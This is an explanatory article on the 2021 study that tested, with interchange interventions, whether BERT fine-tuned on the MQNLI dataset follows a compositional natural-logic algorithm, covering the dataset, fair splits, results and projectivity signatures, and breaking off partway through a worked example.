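# Causal Abstraction of BERT on Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference

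## Background: inference between sentences, BERT, and experiments inside a network

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts of Stanford University studied how BERT, a neural language model from Google, decides which logical relation holds between two sentences. The examples came from Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), an artificial dataset whose sentences follow fixed templates. A short algorithm solves this task exactly. It compares the two sentences word by word, then combines the results into comparisons of phrases and finally of the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT, after training on MQNLI, solves the task by the same steps.

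To find out, they replaced a vector that BERT had computed for one example with the corresponding vector from another example, and checked whether BERT's answer changed as the algorithm predicts. It did for some of the algorithm's intermediate results. A simpler baseline network showed no such agreement. The researchers concluded that BERT's internal representations encode the compositional structure of the MQNLI examples.

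### Natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. In all other cases the pair is neutral.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to crowd workers with an example whose premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

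| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The caption leaves open the dogs' age and why they are running. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

About 2,500 workers wrote hypotheses for other captions in this way, producing the 570,152 pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). When Bowman and colleagues collected further judgments on about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of five annotators agreed on a label in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same event, and is neutral to it otherwise.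 Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by asking workers to describe a single scene, but everyday inference still draws on common sense that nobody has written down as a procedure. In MQNLI, by contrast, an explicit algorithm determines the correct label of every pair, so researchers can compare a network's internal steps with those of a known solution.

### Compositionality

The algorithm behind MQNLI is compositional, a term from the philosophy of language. The principle of compositionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states it, is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. In "Book thieves steal," one grammatical rule joins "book" and "thieves" into a noun phrase, and another joins that phrase with "steal" to make the sentence. Someone who knows the three words and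 the two rules can work out the meaning without having met the sentence before. Defenders of the principle think it helps explain how people understand an enormous number of new sentences. Opponents point to cases in which a sentence's meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting, although the meanings of its parts do not.

Under a stricter variant, local compositionality, the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. If "biblioklepts" means the same as "book thieves", then "Biblioklepts steal" must mean the same as "Book thieves steal", even though one subject is a single word and the other is a phrase. The MQNLI algorithm is local in this way, because once it has computed the relation between two phrases, the words inside them no longer affect the answer. Different pairs of phrases that stand in the same relation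 are therefore interchangeable in every later step, which is why exchanging vectors between examples is informative.

The philosophical principle concerns what determines a meaning, not how a person or machine computes it. A very large lookup table with an entry for every possible MQNLI pair would always give the correct label, and those labels would still depend on the parts of the sentences as the principle requires, but the table would never combine the parts. The question about BERT therefore needs a more demanding sense of compositionality, in which a system computes the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts and the way they combine, with the meanings of the parts as intermediate results. In MQNLI these "meanings" are relations between a piece of the premise and the matching piece of the hypothesis.

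### BERT as a grid of vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network of the same name, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. The smaller of its two main versions, BERT-base, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

BERT-base first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence and one for the sentence it belongs to. Each layer then computes a new vector of 768 numbers for every position, using the vectors from the layer below. These new vectors form a grid with one row for each of the 12 layers and one column for each token, so an input of 20 tokens produces 240 vectors. A site is the vector in one cell of this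 grid, at a given layer and token position.

Attention moves information from one column to another. For each position, an attention head computes weights over all the positions and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. BERT-base has 12 heads in every layer. The weights depend on the vectors, so information flows differently for each input. The remaining operations in a layer work on each position separately. Each position in BERT can draw on positions to its left and right, whereas in OpenAI's GPT, a network of the same size from the same year, each position could draw only on itself and the positions to its left.

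After a few layers, the vector above "dogs" may carry information from anywhere in the input, including the other sentence, because BERT takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence. BERT could represent the relation between a word in the premise and its partner in the hypothesis in either word's column, in a third column, or across several. The network's design doesn't determine which, so Geiger and colleagues had to search for the location.

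Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. They first pre-trained it on books totaling 800 million words and on English Wikipedia, which had 2.5 billion. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels. The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from the pre-trained parameters and adjusts all of them on labeled examples of one task. A network fine-tuned on MQNLI therefore has the same architecture as the general model, but its parameter values are specialized for that task.

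For inference, the input sequence consists of a special classification token (CLS), the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. CLS stands for no word in either sentence. Fine-tuning trains the network to collect in its column whatever the answer requires. The CLS vector from the last layer, C, goes into a single linear layer with one row of 768 weights for each label:

score of label k = Wₖ · C

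BERT's answer is the label with the highest score. For three labels, W adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the 110 million already in BERT. This final step can do little more than read off a result, so almost all of the comparison between the sentences has to happen inside the grid.

### What a test score leaves open

BERT-base was good at natural language inference by the standards of 2018. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a collection with 392,000 training pairs, it labelled 84.6% and 83.4% of the examples correctly, about two points more than GPT. These scores do not show how the network reached its answers, and there was already evidence that a model could label many examples correctly by using shortcuts.

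In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Inference requires the premise, but the classifier still labelled a large share of the test examples correctly, far more than if it had always chosen the most common label. Crowd workers seem to write entailed, neutral and contradictory sentences in recognizably different ways. BERT can exploit such patterns too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a fine-tuned BERT that received only the hypothesis reached 72% accuracy on SNLI examples, where guessing would yield about a third. The paper also reports similar patterns in pairs written by large language models.

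Other shortcuts use both sentences. For example, a network may answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. It will then get "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" wrong, because they contain the same words but neither entails the other. It may still do well on a test set where such pairs are rare. For *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a dataset of pairs with this kind of overlap. BERT did poorly on HANS despite its good results on MultiNLI. According to *SesameBERT* (2019), a paper on a variant of BERT, this suggests that BERT relied on word overlap and similar cues.

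A harder test set can rule out particular shortcuts, but it cannot identify which procedure a model uses, because different procedures can give the same answers on every input. So Geiger and colleagues took BERT's high score on MQNLI as a reason to form a hypothesis about how the model works internally, which they then had to test by other means.

Looking at the parameters does not settle the matter either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with a network's parameters can trace every multiplication that leads to an answer. But a list of more than a billion multiplications gives a human reader no understanding of the principle at work. The goal is a small procedure, stated in terms people understand, that is also true to what happens inside the network. The neuroscientist David Marr called this intermediate level of description the algorithmic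 level. A description can be plausible without having any connection to the network's internal workings, and causal models provide a way to check for that connection.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If the gas supply is connected, the gas level equals the setting of the knob, from 0 to 3. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and is 0 otherwise. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

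Intervening on a variable means overriding its equation and setting its value directly, while leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose someone sets the flame to 1 by some outside means. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention affects only the variables that depend on the one being set. Interventions therefore show which variables influence others, while observation alone may leave this unclear.

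Small algorithms fit this description. Consider one that adds three numbers x, y and z in two steps:

S = x + y
T = S + z

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the output T is 6. An intervention that sets S to 10 changes the output to 13 and leaves x and y unchanged. An algorithm that adds y and z first and then adds x gives the same sum for every input, so comparing outputs can't distinguish it from the original. Intervening on the intermediate sum can distinguish them, because when that sum is held at 10, changing x changes the output of the alternative but not that of the original.

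BERT is a causal model as well, only a much larger one. Its variables are the vectors in the grid. If h(l, i) is the vector at layer l and position i, then for an input of n tokens

h(l, i) = F(i, h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, n))

where F is the function that layer l computes. An intervention replaces one vector with another of the same length and lets the network calculate the rest as usual. All the layers below remain unchanged, as do the other vectors in the same layer, and any effect on the answer must pass through the layers above. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues write out both an addition algorithm and BERT as causal models of this kind.

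With both models in the same form, we can ask whether the small one is an accurate simplification of the large one. The theory of causal abstraction makes this question precise. Roughly, if a variable in the algorithm corresponds to a certain site in the network, then an intervention on the variable and a matching intervention on the site should have the same effect on the answer. Geiger and colleagues took the replacement values from a run on a second input, and named this procedure the interchange intervention. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note, all their variables can be measured and set exactly, unlike the small-scale variables of a brain, an economy or the weather.

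### The two versions of the paper

The first version of the study appeared on June 6, 2021, and a revised version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS followed on October 27. According to the June abstract, BERT realizes the "approximate causal structure" of the algorithm. In the October abstract of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, BERT realizes "parts of" that structure. The June wording suggests that BERT loosely follows the whole algorithm, while the October claim covers only certain intermediate results and leaves open how BERT handles the others.

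The end of the October abstract still claimed to demonstrate that "BERT representations encode the compositional structure of MQNLI", without limiting the claim to parts of that structure. The June version had attributed this to "neural representations" in general, and the abstract in the conference proceedings kept that broader phrase. The experiments support the broader phrase less well, since the baseline was also a neural network and showed none of the structure. They also concern one small model from 2018, fine-tuned on one artificial task. They do not show whether larger networks, or networks in which attention runs only from left to right, handle such sentences similarly.

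## The MQNLI dataset and how well BERT learned it

Every sentence in MQNLI fills the same nine positions:

quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, allowed four quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" and "no") and one negation ("does not"). Each of the other positions has a list of 100 words. The adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional. Where one is missing, a special token for the empty string, written ε, takes its place and adds nothing to the meaning. Each word of the premise therefore has a partner in the same position of the hypothesis, as in this pair from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*:

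| | Quant. | Adj. | Noun | Neg. | Adv. | Verb | Quant. | Adj. | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | not every | sad | baker | ε | fairly | admits | not every | odd | idea |
| Hypothesis | some | ε | baker | does not | ε | admits | no | ε | idea |

The dataset has only one form of each verb, which is why it has "does not admits". The premise means it is false that, for every sad baker, there is some odd idea that the baker does not fairly admit. So at least one sad baker fairly admits all the odd ideas. That baker admits some idea, as the hypothesis requires, so the label is entailment.

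The order of the words settles the scope of quantifiers and negation: an earlier word applies to everything after it. In everyday English, "Every baker does not eat some bread" could mean several things. In MQNLI it has one meaning, which in first-order logic is

∀x (baker(x) → ¬∃y (bread(y) ∧ eats(x, y)))

or, in plain words, no baker eats any bread.

The premise "Every baker eats no bread" and the hypothesis "No angry baker eats no bread" are labeled contradiction, because the hypothesis means that every angry baker eats some bread. "Every silly professor sells not every book" and "Every silly professor sells not every chair" are labeled neutral. The template allows about 33 trillion sentences and more than 10²⁶ pairs.

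### Unrelated content words

Unlike the SNLI example about two dogs in a field, which requires knowing that dogs are animals, MQNLI requires no knowledge of how different words' meanings relate. Two different nouns in the same position are always unrelated, meaning that neither entails the other and both can be true of the same thing. The same goes for verbs, adjectives and adverbs. To compare two content words, a network only has to detect whether they are identical. All the remaining difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negation and modifiers interact.

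This design makes it very easy to tell entailment from contradiction. Let C be the number of negative expressions ("no", "not every" and "does not") in the two sentences together. Geiger and colleagues point out that C is always even if the premise entails the hypothesis and always odd if it contradicts it. In a world where every subject does everything to every object, a sentence without negative expressions is true. In a world where nobody does anything, it is false. Each negative expression reverses the sentence's truth value in both worlds. If C is even, the two sentences either both have an even count and are true in the first world, or both have an odd count and are true in the second, so they cannot contradict each other. If C is odd, one sentence has an even count and the other an odd count, so in one of the two worlds the premise is true and the hypothesis false, and the premise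 cannot entail the hypothesis.

Recognizing neutral pairs is therefore the hard part. A rule that labels a pair "entailment" when C is even and "contradiction" when C is odd gets every neutral pair wrong and all other pairs right. It scores 66.7% on a test set with equal numbers of the three labels, which makes it a stricter baseline for a network than random guessing, at 33.3%.

### How the pairs got their labels

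The 2019 and 2021 papers describe the labelling differently. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues translated each pair into first-order logic and gave it to Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. They also assumed that no expression is empty or true of everything. Without this assumption, "Every baker eats no bread" would not contradict "No angry baker eats no bread", because both could be true if there were no angry bakers. According to the 2021 paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the labels come from the compositional algorithm described earlier, which is based on a theory called natural logic and does not translate the sentences into formulas.

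The prover and the natural-logic tree are two ways of calculating the same labels. The 2019 paper already contains both, as well as the prover's counterpart in the published code, a natural-logic model. Geiger and colleagues needed the tree to construct the training set and to label the relations between phrases. Natural logic in its original form would have disagreed with the prover because it misses some contradictions, such as the one between "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat", so they extended it to cover these cases. They also checked that a learner that builds such a tree from the training data labels every test example correctly, which could not happen if the prover and the tree disagreed about the test labels. The change of description therefore matters little for the experiments on BERT.

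Geiger and colleagues sampled the adjective–noun pairs so that four relations are equally common: the phrases are equivalent, the premise's phrase entails the hypothesis's, the hypothesis's phrase entails the premise's, or the two are independent. They sampled the adverb–verb pairs in the same way. With random sampling, almost all phrase pairs would have been unrelated, because two nouns drawn from a list of 100 differ 99% of the time. Even with these balanced phrases, 98% of the sentence pairs were neutral, so they sampled again to get equal numbers of the three labels.

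### Why a random test set was too easy

An earlier version of the dataset showed that a high score can be misleading. *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2018) used the same template and prover, with 500,000 training pairs and 10,000 separate test pairs. Several ordinary networks reached about 96% on the test set, including an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary in a vector.

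Most of these networks had learned a shortcut. They kept track of the quantifiers, the negation and whether each modifier was present, but largely ignored which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs the sentences contained. Consider this pair:

- Premise: Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock.
- Hypothesis: Every wild baker sells some rock.

A network that only registers "adjective" or "verb" can't distinguish the hypothesis from the premise without its adverb. Dropping the adverb here preserves truth, so the network predicts "entailment", although the correct label is neutral. Geiger and colleagues collected the test pairs that are neutral only because of such differences between content words. The LSTM labelled 26.9% of them correctly, compared with 95.6% of the whole test set. A network with the alignment between the sentences built in labelled 98.1% of the same pairs correctly.

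Testing on combinations that do not occur in training guards against such shortcuts, but the training data must still contain the information a learner needs. If no training example shows how "every" and "no" combine under a certain relation, a learner can't be blamed for getting it wrong. Some earlier tests of logical reasoning had this defect. One held out all examples in which two sentences are equivalent by De Morgan's laws for quantifiers ("not all" is the same as "some … not"), and these were the only examples that showed how certain pairs of quantifiers combine under certain relations.

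### What makes a split fair

The 2019 paper turns this concern into a definition. The definition starts from a composition tree with the words at the bottom. Each node above them has a local function that calculates its value from the values of its children, and the value at the top is the answer. For MQNLI, the values in between are mostly semantic relations between phrases.

The definition also uses a very simple learner. It receives the tree, together with training examples that give the correct value at every node. At each node it writes down which inputs led to which output. To solve a new example, it looks up the output at each node in turn, from the words to the top. It never generalizes within a local function, and it has no entry for an input it has not seen. A training set is fair with respect to a task if this learner can solve the task perfectly after seeing it. The following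 condition guarantees fairness:

For each node above the words, the training set includes every possible input to that node's local function at least once.

The condition concerns only local inputs, so a test example as a whole may be new. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight small sentences of propositional logic. Each consists of a truth value, the operator ⇒ ("if … then"), and a second truth value preceded by either ¬ ("not") or ε, which again changes nothing. A sentence is false only if the left side of ⇒ is true and the right side is false.

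| Set | Sentence | Lower node | Upper node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| Training | F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | εT = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | F ⇒ T = T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | εF = F | F ⇒ F = T |

All four possible inputs to the lower node (¬ or ε, with T or F) occur in the training sentences, and so do all four possible inputs to the upper node. The simple learner can therefore solve the test sentences without having seen them. For T ⇒ ¬T, it looks up ¬T and finds F, then looks up T ⇒ F and finds F.

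A learner that does not break the sentence into steps may do worse. In the training half, the two truth values always differ, so a learner can ignore the one on the right. The rule "answer F if the left side is T and there is no ¬, otherwise answer T" fits all four training sentences, even though it doesn't follow the tree. On the test half, it gets T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT wrong.

### The hardest fair split

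MQNLI's generating algorithm has a setting called the ratio, from 0 to 1, which controls how many combinations may occur in training. Several variants can give a node the same value. In the small example, ¬F and εT both make the right side of ⇒ true. With a ratio of 1, both variants can occur with either value on the left, and the training set contains all eight sentences. With a ratio of 0, each variant occurs with only one value on the left, which gives the split in the table. Between 0 and 1, the ratio is the share of variants that may occur in every combination.

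In MQNLI, a ratio of 0 restricts which phrases occur together in training. For instance, the pair "idea"/"idea" might appear only where the two adjectives are the same, and "bread"/"bread" only where the hypothesis lacks an adjective that the premise has. Both noun pairs stand in the same relation, so a learner that represents them only by that relation can treat them interchangeably. The training data provides no evidence about the missing combinations if the learner treats the pairs as separate cases.

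This is the hardest split because it permits only the combinations that fairness requires. A higher ratio adds redundant examples and makes the test depend more on memory. "Minimal" refers to the permitted combinations, not the number of examples. The largest table the simple learner has to fill compares two adjectives or two adverbs and has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. Geiger and colleagues drew 500,000 training pairs at random from the permitted ones and 10,000 test pairs from the rest, and confirmed that the simple learner gets all the test pairs right.

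The learner requires the correct value at every node. To give the neural networks the same information and make the comparison fair, the researchers trained them on labelled phrases as well as whole sentences in both 2019 and 2021.

### The scores

The table shows accuracy on the hardest split, in percent. The 2019 figures are averages over five training runs.

| Network | Year | How it processes the pair | Training | Test |
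|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 2019 | averages the word vectors of each sentence | 88.04 | 53.99 |
| TreeNN | 2019 | combines each sentence along its own tree | 67.01 | 53.73 |
| LSTM encoder | 2019 | reads each sentence word by word | 98.43 | 52.51 |
| Attention LSTM | 2019 | reads word by word, with attention between the sentences | 73.66 | 47.28 |
| CompTreeNN | 2019 | combines both sentences along the aligned tree | 99.65 | 80.21 |
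| CompTreeNTN | 2019 | the same, with a more powerful combining function | 99.92 | 90.32 |
| BiLSTM | 2021 | reads the joined sentences in both directions | 99.42 | 46.32 |
| BERT | 2021 | attention across both sentences in every layer | 99.99 | 88.50 |

The LSTM's accuracy fell from 96% on the random split to 52.51%. All five networks without pre-training or a built-in alignment scored below the 66.7% that counting negative expressions would give. Even TreeNN's best single run reached only 65.76%. In 2019, increasing capacity by doubling the vector length from 100 to 200 numbers left the results almost unchanged.

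BERT's 88.50% is clearly better, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* makes its lead look larger than it was. The paper's results table includes CompTreeNN, which the paper describes as an idealized upper bound that BERT surpassed, but omits CompTreeNTN, which had scored 90.32% two years earlier. The 1.8-point difference is small, since BERT's score falls within CompTreeNTN's 95% confidence interval of about 87.6% to 93.0%. However, the BERT figure comes from the run that scored best on a separate development set, which favors BERT in a comparison with a five-run average. BERT probably did about as well as the best specialist model, or slightly worse.

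The 2021 paper also wrongly states that in 2019 only specialized tree-structured models had exceeded 50%. Its own table lists 53.99% for CBoW, which has no tree, and 53.73% for TreeNN, which has a tree for each sentence but was not designed for this task. The LSTM encoder had passed 50% too. The statement would be correct with a threshold of two thirds, so the paper's conclusion that BERT was the first general-purpose network to do well on this split still stands.

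The reason for BERT's success is less clear. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues attributed the standard networks' poor results to their architecture. CBoW, TreeNN and the LSTM encoder compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, whereas the algorithm compares them piece by piece from the start. BERT can compare words across the sentences in every layer. But the BiLSTM also received both sentences as one sequence, and it had the lowest score. BERT's architecture was not sufficient by itself either, because BERT reached only about 49.1% without pre-training.

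Pre-training thus accounts for much of the gap, and the 2019 networks could not have benefited from it because their version of the dataset replaced the English words with arbitrary symbols. It also treated "not every" and "does not" as single symbols. For BERT, the researchers used English and split each of these expressions into two tokens, so that the network could use what it had learned about "not" and "every" in pre-training. They added more ε tokens to keep all sentences the same length. The difference between the two years' scores therefore reflects changes in pre-training and data as well as architecture.

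BERT cannot have got 88.50% by recalling whole training pairs, because the test consists of combinations excluded from training. It must have learned something that carries over to new combinations, so the compositional algorithm is a reasonable hypothesis about how it works internally. But the algorithm makes no mistakes, and BERT mislabelled about 1,150 of the 10,000 test pairs, so it must have done something else on at least those pairs.

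### Later results

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) brought BERT's accuracy on this split close to 100% by using the algorithm to create additional training signals. The remaining errors in the original study were therefore not due to the size or design of BERT-base.

Nobody seems to have published a serious test of a newer language model on MQNLI. Zur fine-tuned GPT-2 in the notebook *Nested Hierarchical Structure with MQNLI*, but only to demonstrate a software library. The notebook uses a tiny variant of the dataset with two quantifiers, two nouns for each position and seven labels instead of three. After one pass through 100 training examples, GPT-2 labelled 17% of examples correctly, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Zur's commentary says the model learned the task, but its accuracy is too close to chance to support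 that.

The lack of newer results fits a general trend. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), the papers that introduced large language models after GPT-3 did not report results on any natural language inference benchmark. The closest recent evidence comes from *Q-COMP*, a dataset of 14,160 items with up to four nested quantifiers. The language models tested on it did much worse as the nesting deepened, which its creators take as a sign that the models do not process quantifiers compositionally. However, the task is to pick out the objects that fit a description or to judge whether a description is true, so the results do not indicate how the models would label MQNLI pairs.

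## The natural-logic algorithm that solves the task

Natural logic derives inferences directly from the words of two sentences. The idea goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Earlier modern versions covered containment, so they could infer "Some birds talk" from "Some parrots talk" because parrots are birds. They did not represent exclusion, so they could not infer "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat". *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) added exclusion, and the MQNLI algorithm builds on that version.

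### Seven relations between two sets

In this theory, the meaning of a word is a set, so "bird" stands for the set of all birds. Two sets x and y divide the universe U into four regions, which contain the things in both sets, only in x, only in y, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes 16 combinations. In nine of them, x or y is empty or contains everything. MacCartney and Manning leave these out because phrases like "round square cupola" are rare in everyday speech. The remaining seven combinations are the semantic relations.

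| Relation of x to y | Example | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | x = y | x and y contain the same things |
| forward entailment | crow, bird | x ⊂ y | every x is a y, but not every y is an x |
| reverse entailment | European, French | x ⊃ y | every y is an x, but not every x is a y |
| negation | human, nonhuman | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | everything is exactly one of the two |
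| alternation | cat, dog | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | nothing is both, and some things are neither |
| cover | animal, nonhuman | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | everything is at least one, and some things are both |
| independence | hungry, hippo | all other cases | none of the above |

The relations depend only on what the words mean, so "baker" and "professor" are independent even in a town where no baker is a professor.

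The same definitions apply to sentences if the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences stand in alternation, for example, if no situation makes both true but some situation makes both false. The three labels of the inference task then group the seven relations as follows:

| Label | Relations of premise to hypothesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | equivalence, forward entailment | The hypothesis is true in every situation in which the premise is true. |
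| contradiction | negation, alternation | No situation makes both true. |
| neutral | reverse entailment, cover, independence | If the premise is true, the hypothesis may be true or false. |

The algorithm can't start with only three labels, because relations with the same label can behave differently inside a longer sentence. The relation of "eats bread" to "eats stale bread" is reverse entailment, while "eats bread" and "sells bread" are independent. Both pairs would be labeled neutral if they were full sentences. Negating both phrases in the first pair gives forward entailment, since whoever does not eat bread does not eat stale bread, but the second pair remains independent when negated.

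### Projectivity

Words such as "not" and "every" work like functions that take a phrase and return a larger one. The projectivity signature of a function f, written P_f, is a table that shows how f changes the relation between two phrases:

If A stands in relation R to B, then f(A) stands in relation P_f(R) to f(B).

The signature of "not" swaps forward with reverse entailment and alternation with cover, and leaves the other three relations unchanged. For example, "French" and "German" are related by alternation, so "not French" and "not German" are related by cover. Everyone is at least one of these, and a Spaniard is both.

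Signatures can be applied one after another. MacCartney and Manning give the example "Nobody can enter without pants." "Pants" forward-entails "clothes". "Without" reverses this relation, "can" preserves it, and "nobody" reverses it again, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes."

A quantifier has two arguments, a noun phrase and a predicate, and may affect entailment differently in each. "Every" reverses entailment in its first argument, so "Every bird sings" entails "Every crow sings". It preserves entailment in its second argument, so "Every bird sings loudly" entails "Every bird sings".

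### Why pairs of operators need their own tables

A projectivity signature covers only cases where the same function applies to both phrases, but in MQNLI the premise may have "some" where the hypothesis has "every". MacCartney and Manning handle such cases by turning the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time, finding the relation that each edit produces, and joining these relations. If x has relation R to y, and y has relation S to z, the join of R and S is the relation of x to z. For example, "fish" and "human" are in alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" are in negation, so the relation of "fish" to "nonhuman" is forward entailment.

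However, 17 of the 49 possible joins leave more than one relation open. MacCartney and Manning's program then falls back on independence, the least informative relation. This is how their method goes wrong on "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat":

1. "Some dog eats" stands in reverse entailment to "every dog eats".
2. "Every dog eats" stands in alternation to "every dog does not eat".
3. The join of reverse entailment and alternation may be reverse entailment, negation, alternation, cover or independence, so the answer is independence.

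Inserting "does not" before changing the quantifier doesn't help. The two steps are then cover and reverse entailment, and their join leaves the same five relations possible. The correct relation is negation, because "every dog does not eat" means in MQNLI that no dog eats, so exactly one of the two sentences is true. The method loses this information because it relates the premise and the hypothesis through a third sentence, and their relations to "every dog eats" don't determine their relation to each other.

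Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced joint projectivity signatures in 2019. For two functions f and g, the joint signature P_f/g gives the result directly:

If X stands in relation R to Y, then f(X) stands in relation P_f/g(R) to g(Y).

If f and g are the same, this is the ordinary signature. The next table shows the joint signatures of "every" and "some" for the second argument when the premise and hypothesis have the same noun phrase. The first quantifier is from the premise and the second is from the hypothesis.

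| Relation between the predicates | every/every | some/some | every/some | some/every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | equivalence | equivalence | forward entailment | reverse entailment |
| forward entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | independence |
| reverse entailment | reverse entailment | reverse entailment | independence | reverse entailment |
| negation | alternation | cover | negation | negation |
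| alternation | alternation | independence | alternation | alternation |
| cover | independence | cover | cover | cover |
| independence | independence | independence | independence | independence |

"Eats" and "does not eat" are negations of each other, and the some/every column correctly gives negation for the two sentences about dogs. The older method misses the negation, alternation and cover entries in the two mixed columns.

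The signatures for "no" and "not every" follow from these, because "no" means "not some". For instance, to compare "every" with "no", one applies the every/some signature and then the signature for "not" appearing only in the hypothesis.

### The composition tree

The algorithm arranges these calculations in a tree. At the bottom are the 18 words of the two sentences, including the empty word ε, in nine pairs with one word from each sentence. Three functions compute everything above them:

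- REL compares two nouns or two verbs and returns their semantic relation.
- PROJ takes two modifiers, two quantifiers, or two entries from the negation position, and returns their joint projectivity signature.
- COMP applies a signature to one or two relations and returns the relation between the larger phrases.

There are 14 intermediate nodes between the words and the final result:

| Node | Function | Computed from | Possible values |
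|---|---|---|---|
| N_Subj | REL | subject nouns | 2 relations |
| V | REL | verbs | 2 relations |
| N_Obj | REL | object nouns | 2 relations |
| Adj_Subj | PROJ | subject adjectives | 4 signatures |
| Adv | PROJ | adverbs | 4 signatures |
| Adj_Obj | PROJ | object adjectives | 4 signatures |
| Neg | PROJ | "does not" or ε | 4 signatures |
| Q_Subj | PROJ | subject quantifiers | 16 signatures |
| Q_Obj | PROJ | object quantifiers | 16 signatures |
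| NP_Subj | COMP | Adj_Subj, N_Subj | 4 relations |
| VP | COMP | Adv, V | 4 relations |
| NP_Obj | COMP | Adj_Obj, N_Obj | 4 relations |
| QP_Obj | COMP | Q_Obj, VP, NP_Obj | all 7 relations |
| NegP | COMP | Neg, QP_Obj | all 7 relations |

At the top of the tree, COMP combines Q_Subj, NP_Subj and NegP to compute the relation between the two sentences, which can be any of the seven natural-logic relations.

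REL returns equivalence if the two words are the same and independence if they differ. This reduces 10,000 possible pairs of nouns to two values.

PROJ needs only four signatures for modifiers. If both phrases have the same modifier, or neither has one, the relation between the nouns or verbs is unchanged. The other three signatures matter only when the nouns or verbs are the same. In that case, a modifier in the premise alone gives forward entailment, one in the hypothesis alone gives reverse entailment, and two different modifiers give independence. In his small version of the tree, Zur names the four values after these results: equivalence, forward entailment, reverse entailment and independence.

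These rules work because MQNLI treats every modifier as intersective, so an angry baker is someone who is angry and a baker. Not all English adjectives are intersective. MacCartney and Manning point out that a former student is not a student, so removing "former" gives alternation instead of forward entailment.

The nodes for quantifiers and negation do not simplify their input. Each of the 16 pairs of quantifiers has its own signature, so Q_Subj and Q_Obj contain the same information as the words. Geiger and colleagues note that PROJ creates no intermediate representation at these nodes. But NP_Obj discards much of the information in its input. For example, it has the same value for "stale bread" and "bread" as for "odd idea" and "idea", although the pairs have no words in common.

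### A worked example

Consider this premise and hypothesis:

- Premise: every baker happily eats some stale bread.
- Hypothesis: some angry baker does not eat some bread.

By the scope rule of MQNLI, the hypothesis means that some angry baker eats no bread. The main results are:

| Node | Phrase in the premise | Phrase in the hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP_Obj | stale bread | bread | forward entailment |
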